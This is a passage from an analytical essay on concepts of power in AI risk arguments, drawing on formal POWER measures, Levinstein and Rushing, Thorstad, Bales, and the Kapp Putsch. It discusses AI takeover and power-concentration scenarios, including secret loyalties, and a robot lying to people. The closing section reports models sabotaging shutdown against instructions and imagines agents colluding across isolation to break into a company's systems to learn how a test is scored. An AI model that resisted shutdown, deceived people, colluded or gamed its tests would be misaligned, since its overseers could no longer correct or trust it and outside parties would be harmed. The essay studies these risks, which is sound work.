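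Suppose the workers now form a union that calls all ten out on strike whenever at least six vote for it. The chance that one worker's vote decides the result rises from 16 to 25 percent, and her POWER rises from 0.527 to 0.541. But her score on Heitzig and Potham's measure falls to −0.31 bits. Her chance of getting success if she aims for it is now 0.50, and her chance of getting failure if she aims for that is 0.75. The measure squares these chances, so losing a nearly certain result lowers her score more than the better chance of a strike raises it. A robot that maximised this score would have a slight reason to discourage the union.

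This result depends on the choice of exponent and on the assumption that the workers' goals vary independently. Real workers in one factory often want the same thing, partly because they have talked about it. Averaging over other people's possible goals removes the agreement that Arendt considers essential.

Heitzig and Potham also note that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped those people reach their goals. It could tell each worker, falsely, that the other nine had already decided to strike. If they believed it, all ten might walk out and win. They would act as if they had promised each other to strike, though none of them had, and their cooperation would last only until they discussed what each had actually decided.

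*Defining dangerous AI* (2025) separates an agent's capacity from its relations with others. It introduces "power-intelligence", the capacity to exert influence across a class of similar environments that contain several agents. It also distinguishes competition, dependence and complementarity between agents, and counts an AI system as dangerous if it combines high power-intelligence with relations that might give it an incentive to harm others. The separation is useful because the same capacity can threaten a competitor and help a partner. Like the measures based on POWER, it takes the agents as given, so it doesn't model how a group forms.

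### When shared power can grow

Arendt held that people can share power without dividing up a fixed amount. The theorem about constant-sum games applies only where one side's gain is the other's loss, so it does not contradict her.

Outside such games, one can calculate when sharing pays. Suppose two neighbours can each choose between two outcomes alone, so each has a POWER of 2/3. If they pool their efforts they can reach any of m outcomes, but they have unrelated goals and toss a coin to decide who chooses. Each then has a POWER of

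m/(2(m + 1)) + 1/4

At m = 5, each neighbour's POWER with pooling is exactly 2/3, the same as without it. Pooling lowers POWER for both when there are fewer than five outcomes and raises it for both when there are more. At m = 9, each has 0.70. Sharing can therefore increase both neighbours' POWER even if they agree on nothing, as long as together they can reach enough outcomes that neither could reach alone. If their goals overlap, they need fewer new outcomes to benefit.

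The factory contains both kinds of relation once the model includes the employer. Suppose the employer gets 1 if the strike fails and each worker gets 0.1 if it succeeds, ignoring lost pay and giving the employer no moves. The rewards always add up to 1, so this is a constant-sum game. If nobody strikes, the employer has a POWER of 1 and the workers have 0. If all ten strike, each worker has 0.1 and the employer has 0. Both situations are Nash equilibria, and total POWER is 1 in each.

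All of the POWER passes from the employer to the workers between the two cases, although nobody's goals, tools or legal rights have changed. The theorem fixes the total POWER, but who holds it depends on whether the workers expect one another to walk out.

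## Judging whether an AI with more options would take power from people

In the factory example, the workers' gain is the employer's loss because the rewards always add up to 1. We can't tell from the definition of POWER whether an AI system and the people around it are in a game like that. Anyone who infers that people have lost power because the system has more options has to describe what the system would do with those options and what people could still do afterwards.

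### Three meanings of power in one argument

Levinstein and Rushing examine a common argument for an AI catastrophe, in which one premise is that AI systems with goals will be under pressure to pursue power at people's expense. They think this premise plays on three meanings of "power":

- Resource control power is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's work. The US president has a lot of it. Control of all the iron on Earth would count, but control of one of Jupiter's moons would not.
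- Goal robust power is being well placed to achieve one particular goal whatever happens. A chess player who controls the centre of the board has it, even if she can't yet see how she will win.
- Goal agnostic power is the kind described earlier, which depends on how likely an observer thinks the agent is to get what it wants.

Suppose the delivery robot's only goal is to bring coffee to the third floor. A spare battery makes its plan more robust. A master key would help with many goals, so a visitor who doesn't know the robot's goal might expect it to look for one. But the key is useless to this robot if the kitchen is never locked. Control of the building's water supply would give the robot power over a resource everyone there needs.

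Someone arguing for one of these can move to the next without justifying the step. The robot will plausibly protect its plan, and keys and money plausibly help with most goals, but it doesn't follow that the robot will take over the water supply. Levinstein and Rushing think an AI system would predictably seek goal robust power, but find it much less clear that it would seek control of resources, which is what matters most for humanity's survival.

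The best way to protect a plan depends on the agent's goal and abilities, just as a car gets you to work reliably only if you can drive. The system in Bostrom's example, which calculates the digits of pi, needs computers. It could seize the chip factories, but Levinstein and Rushing suggest that it might do better to look after an economy that keeps producing and improving chips. A system without a body might also want people around to trade with. But it would have a motive for a takeover if people threatened its survival or if it needed large amounts of a material that they also need.

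So the argument depends on what is most likely to upset the system's plan. A robot whose main problem is an unreliable lift needs a second route upstairs. But if the main problem is an operator who may switch it off, protecting the plan means limiting what the operator can do, and then goal robust power does require power over a person. It is plausible that operators are the main problem, since they do switch systems off and replace them, but this is a separate premise that needs its own evidence.

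Levinstein and Rushing recommend agnosticism about whether AI systems will seek dangerous power until we know what goals the systems have and how they could achieve them. They still estimate a 25 percent chance that an advanced system will pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

*Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) argues that the usual forecasts about artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with abilities about as broad as a person's, assume that such a system would understand the world much as we do. Without that assumption, an AGI might ignore money and political office, and it might discover kinds of power that nobody has listed. That would make the usual forecasts less reliable, but it would also make the usual warning signs less useful.

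### How much power, and for what

Thorstad points out that power in Turner and colleagues' sense is compatible with any goal. An agent that seeks a better position for achieving its goals may want to benefit humanity or save the whales. A doctor who wants to end malaria also looks for money, staff and political contacts.

This is right about the theorems, but a wish to benefit people doesn't guarantee that they keep their power. Someone who takes over an elderly relative's bank account to protect her from fraud may help her but leave her unable to spend her own money. An AI system that wanted people to be healthy might make them healthier by deciding what they eat. To leave people in charge, it would have to value their control over their lives as well as their welfare.

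Thorstad's other main point is about how far agents would go. He uses "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" for the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain goals so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He notes that few people try to rule the world, partly because they expect to fail but also because most find the prospect unappealing.

A slightly wrong goal isn't enough to produce a catastrophe of this kind. Thorstad's example is a system that puts a little too much value on people drinking green tea. He describes two flaws that would be serious enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", a system gives far too little weight to people losing their power. In "rapid swamping", a system can get so much of something else it values that the gain outweighs even a serious concern for people.

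Suppose a system values each coffee it delivers at 1, and taking over the world would let it deliver 10 billion more. If it counts human disempowerment as a loss of 1 billion, it takes over, because the extra coffee is worth more than the loss. If the total value of coffee can't exceed 1 million, it leaves people alone. But if it counts disempowerment as a loss of only 1,000, it takes over even with that limit. Limiting a system's ambitions therefore helps only if the system also gives enough weight to human disempowerment.

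Thorstad finds little in the theorems that bears on either flaw. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but Thorstad thinks their results support at most the claim that a system already pursuing catastrophic goals would resist shutdown. He also reports an argument by Gallow that disempowering people could reduce a system's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. The effect would depend on what those people were doing, since a customer adds to a robot's options while an operator with an off switch can remove them all.

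However, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a stronger claim than the AI argument requires. Carlsmith's fourth premise is only that some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways. If one customer in a thousand is a bank robber, the claim that a wide range of customers rob banks is false, but the bank still needs guards. The danger depends on how capable the worst systems are and how well everyone else, including other AI systems, can stop them.

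### Three ways for people to lose power

Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems gain a great deal of power and do not care about human flourishing, and asks what people would then lose. He distinguishes three forms of disempowerment.

| Form | What happens to people | Sense of power involved |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI systems have illegitimate control over them | Power-over |
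| Incapacitation | They can no longer build decent lives, with food, shelter and friendships | Power-to |
| Disenfranchisement | Humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation | Closest to power-with |

Bales argues that an AI system might seek power over people because their work is useful to it and because they could interfere with it. These reasons apply only if the system's abilities fall in what he calls the "Goldilocks zone". A weaker system couldn't control people, and a much stronger one would have no use for their work and wouldn't be threatened by their interference. If AI improves gradually, some systems will probably pass through this zone, but Bales allows that the zone may not exist, because any system able to control people might already be too capable to need to.

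The argument that an AI would dominate people is also most straightforward if force works better than trade. Countries often find it cheaper to buy from their neighbours than to invade them. An AI that used force would risk being shut down, and people could retaliate with the help of other AI systems. Trade can still do harm, since a lender can dictate terms to a country that depends on its loans, but the argument needs additional steps if the AI trades instead of using force.

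An AI system can incapacitate people without controlling them. If it takes most of the land, energy and raw materials, people can't live well even if the system ignores them, so the Goldilocks zone doesn't matter here. The risk depends instead on whether the system has what Bales calls a broadly-scoped goal. A stock-trading system has a narrow goal if it aims only to give advice on one trade within the next minute, and a broad goal if it aims to make as much money as possible, by any means and with no time limit. Many systems with narrow goals could also do serious damage together, but Bales leaves this possibility aside.

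Disenfranchisement mostly requires broad goals too, because a system that only has to advise on one trade has little reason to steer civilisation. Bales calls existing arguments that AI systems will have such goals speculative, and guesses that these systems won't seek power insatiably. But he grants that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if systems become far more capable than people and pursue unlimited goals.

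Measures based on individual options detect incapacitation better than the other two losses, and they can miss domination entirely. Suppose an AI system controls a city's food, heating and police, and so could starve the residents tomorrow, but never interferes with anyone. The residents' POWER is as high as before, because the calculation takes the system's actual behaviour as given. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that someone with control over others can dominate them without ever using it, and Robert Sparrow has applied this idea to AI. Bales accepts that such a city would plausibly be dominated, but he concentrates on cases where systems actively use their control.

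Individual POWER scores also barely fall when people are disenfranchised. Suppose 1,000,001 people vote at random on two plans for their city and care only about which one wins. One person's vote decides the result with a probability of about 0.0008, so her POWER is 0.5001. If an AI system takes over the decision, her POWER falls to 0.5. If the voters are treated as a single agent, their POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

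### The Kapp Putsch in three vocabularies

A failed coup in Germany shows how the formal, Searlean and Arendtian accounts would describe the same events. On 13 March 1920, several thousand men under a naval captain, Hermann Ehrhardt, marched into Berlin to overthrow the elected government, which had ordered their brigade to disband. The defence minister, Gustav Noske, had asked senior army officers to defend the city, and nearly all declined. Most ministers fled, and Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official from East Prussia, declared himself chancellor, but he gave up on 17 March.

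Measured by their options, the plotters began in a strong position. They had armed men in the government district and could enter any ministry, arrest anyone they found there and announce what they liked. A modeller who also listed "appoint a cabinet" and "dissolve parliament" among their options would have given them a high POWER value. But to govern, they needed other people to carry out their decisions. An accurate model would include the probability that those people would do so, which neither Kapp nor his opponents knew on the first morning.

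In Searle's terms, too few people counted Kapp as chancellor, even though he sat at the chancellor's desk. Senior officials in the ministries refused his orders. The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, refused to give him money because he had no authority to sign for it. According to an often-told story, Kapp then suggested taking the money by force, and Ehrhardt replied that he was an officer, not a safecracker. Force might have opened the vault, as the burglar opened Lind's safe, but it wouldn't have made Kapp's next signature valid. Kapp did have partial recognition, though. Some military commanders and provincial officials supported him, especially in the east, and others waited to see who would win.

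Arendt would focus on the general strike, because in her terms the strikers had power while the plotters had only the means of violence. Social Democrats and trade unions called the strike on the first day, and by common estimates as many as 12 million people took part. Berlin lost its electricity, gas, trams and trains, and most newspapers stopped printing. The plotters still had their weapons, but they couldn't make the city run with them.

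These descriptions are compatible in some places. The central bank could refuse a payment by itself, but the strike worked only because millions joined it. The first day was a Saturday, so the strike didn't have its full effect until Monday, and officials were already refusing orders before then. Historians disagree about how much the refusals and the strike each contributed. An account in terms of options can include both, but predicting who will refuse also requires an explanation like Searle's or Arendt's.

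The aftermath fits Arendt less well. In Bavaria, military leaders used the crisis to push out the Social Democratic state government, and its conservative successor stayed in office. In the Ruhr, some workers took up arms and went on fighting. The army had refused to fire on Ehrhardt's men, but it and volunteer units, some of which had supported the putsch, crushed the workers and killed more than a thousand people. So the putsch is good evidence that plotters need cooperation, but not that joint action generally defeats force.

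### Whether machines could replace the people who refused

Kapp needed soldiers, clerks, bankers and electricians, but a plotter with sufficiently capable AI systems might need far fewer people. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares this with the workforces of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs about 1.5 million. Whoever runs such a large undertaking has to persuade the people involved that it is at least acceptable, but someone who used AI workers might not have to.

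A simple model shows how this changes who has power. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of four groups, and each goes along with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. If all four do, the plotters can impose any of nine policies. If even one group refuses, the old government returns. Each group cares only about whether the coup succeeds, and machines that replace a group always obey. With independent uniform rewards, the results are:

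| Groups still needed | Chance of success | Plotters' POWER | POWER of each group still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 0.66 | 0.585 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.76 | 0.633 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.82 | 0.667 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.90 | – |

A group that machines have replaced has a POWER of 0.5, since it can no longer affect the result. But the groups that are still needed gain POWER as others are replaced, because each remaining group's refusal is more likely to decide the result. If machines did everything except maintain the machines, the maintenance engineers alone could stop the coup.

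The model assumes that the groups decide independently, but real groups watch each other, so it exaggerates how much replacing only some of them helps the plotters. If all four always made the same decision, the coup would have an 80 percent chance of success whether it needed four groups or one, and the chance would rise only when the last group was replaced.

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe two kinds of dependence that AI could remove. Rulers have needed a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn against them. They have also needed ordinary people's labour, military service and cooperation. Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to secure outcomes one favours, including when others resist, which covers both power-to and power-over. They keep the two distinct by treating gaining power, using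 it to disempower most people, and making that disempowerment permanent as separate conditions.

80,000 Hours describes several ways a small group could gain control of automated armed forces. Officials might have the systems trained to obey one leader instead of the law. A developer might give them a secret loyalty that testers fail to notice, or an attacker might take them over by hacking. 80,000 Hours admits that these scenarios may sound far-fetched and that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. But it points out that a few battalions have sometimes seized power without any technological advantage by persuading other forces not to intervene; most of the army also stood aside in Berlin.

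One objection is that AI systems can also refuse orders. A system trained to check whether an order is lawful might have refused Kapp money as the Reichsbank did, although a payment system that accepts anyone with the right password would have paid him. The remedies 80,000 Hours lists include training AI systems to follow the law and auditing them for hidden loyalties. With automation, people would then decide which orders to refuse during the months when they design and test the systems, rather than on the day of the coup. That would be safer in one respect, because nobody could force a system to comply by threatening family members, but riskier in another, because a single flaw could affect every copy.

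Plotters might also be unable to trust their AI systems. Someone who replaces all his officers with AI systems has no officers left to restrain those systems if they turn on him. 80,000 Hours mentions that this might deter people from trying to take power, but an attempt by a few people might equally end with AI systems holding it.

Even a successful coup gives its leaders control of only one government, and other countries, companies and AI developers could still oppose them. The profile gives other reasons why power might stay distributed, such as AI turning out less powerful than many expect, no developer getting far ahead of its rivals, or voters and regulators defending their position. It still ranks the risk among the world's most pressing problems, because people couldn't easily reverse the result. If machines did all the economic and military work, it argues, people would have no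 labour to withhold, so strikes and uprisings would be ineffective.

Most of this work is about people who use AI to take power rather than AI systems that pursue their own goals. The argument about dependence is much the same for both, because Arendt's button for robot soldiers would work whether a person or a machine decided to press it.

### Losing power without a plot

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence even if no AI system or person tried to take it. They say economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on human work and thought, so they do badly if they neglect the people who provide it. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this dependence because we have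 never seen a society without it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, workers will by default receive less money and have less to spend. Firms that insist on human oversight may lose out to firms that don't. Young people may stop training for jobs they expect to be automated, which makes automation of those jobs more likely. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and rich companies can influence the laws that might have slowed automation.

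Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people stay well off but direct a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to meet basic needs. Scarcity can turn the first into the second. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while people's share of spending falls from 100 to 20 percent. Their spending doubles, so they can buy twice as many machine-made goods if the prices of those goods stay the same. But the supply of land is fixed, and if every buyer spends the same fraction of their budget on it, people end up with a fifth of the land they had. Whether they have gained or lost options depends on whether their goals require goods or land.

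In Bales's terms, relative disempowerment resembles disenfranchisement and absolute disempowerment resembles incapacitation. Domination fits less well because there may be nobody who dominates, a situation closer to Arendt's "rule by Nobody". The argument also doesn't need the instrumental convergence thesis, because competition between firms and states would cause most of the disempowerment even if no AI system ever sought options for itself. Doubts about the power-seeking theorems therefore don't rebut it.

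In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts treat technology as the force that drives events and leave out organised resistance. He argues they include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People respond to what they expect AI to do, not just to what it has done. Just as a rumour that a bank is about to fail can bring it down, fear of losing work could lead to strikes, new parties or bans long before machines can do most jobs. Jedlička calls the resulting break in social life a "social singularity". He thinks some of the most serious disruption might come from this reaction, as well as from AI itself.

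Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, that people would notice and coordinate. They answer that pressure in one area weakens resistance in others, as when companies use their growing wealth to sway politics and public opinion. Their answer explains why resistance might fail but doesn't show that it will. Jedlička's critique doesn't show that resistance would succeed either, and he means his historical comparisons only as illustrations.

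The strikers who opposed the Kapp Putsch had labour to withhold, which suggests that timing is crucial. People who organise while hospitals, power stations and armies still depend on them can demand lasting protections, such as shares in AI companies or a legal requirement that people approve certain decisions. If they wait until nobody needs their work, they will have only the rights that others still recognise.

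Those rights might give people substantial protection. Retired people can't strike, yet in many countries they keep their pensions and property. But they also vote, have relatives who work, and receive pensions that today's workers hope to receive one day, and it is hard to know how secure they would be without these advantages. If machines had replaced judges, police and bank staff, people would also have to rely on machines to enforce a right to income from AI companies.

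### Agents that act without authority

Some of the models that Schlatter and colleagues tested sabotaged a shutdown even after being told not to interfere. In a similar but larger hypothetical case, a developer tests the computer security skills of 1,000 copies of an AI agent and means to keep them isolated from one another. The agents find a way to exchange messages, and 600 of them break into an outside company's computers to find out how the test is scored.

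Like the burglar at Lind's safe, these agents can break in but have no right to. Their aim matters too, because finding out how the scoring works helps them secure one particular goal but gives them no control of resources that humanity needs. The break-in still harms a company unconnected to the test, so agents can harm people without wanting power over them.

The break-in doesn't amount to disempowerment in Bales's sense as long as the developer's staff still control the computers and can stop the agents. If such a case occurred, it would be better evidence about what agents will do without permission than about whether people could stop a system trying to disempower them.

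It is harder to decide whether the 600 agents are acting in concert in Arendt's sense. They communicate, and together they do something their operators never told them to do. From the outside, this resembles her description of a group whose members come together and begin something.

But in *The Human Condition* Arendt ties action to plurality, the fact that all people are human but no two are the same. Agents that run on one model may have much less plurality. If 600 copies react alike to the same situation, they could be closer to one agent in 600 places, and Arendt might group them with the implements that multiply a single agent's strength. The copies don't all behave alike, since 400 agents stay out, but we can't tell from the numbers alone whether any of those 400 refused.

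An experimenter could look for the features Arendt and Markell consider important by checking whether agents keep commitments to each other when breaking them would help with their own tasks. The experimenter could also check whether the group stays together after the task that started it has ended, and whether it can take up an aim that none of its members had before. The answers would also matter to people trying to contain such a group. Fixing a flaw in a test should stop all the agents if they were only reacting to that flaw, but they might carry on if they relied on commitments to one another.
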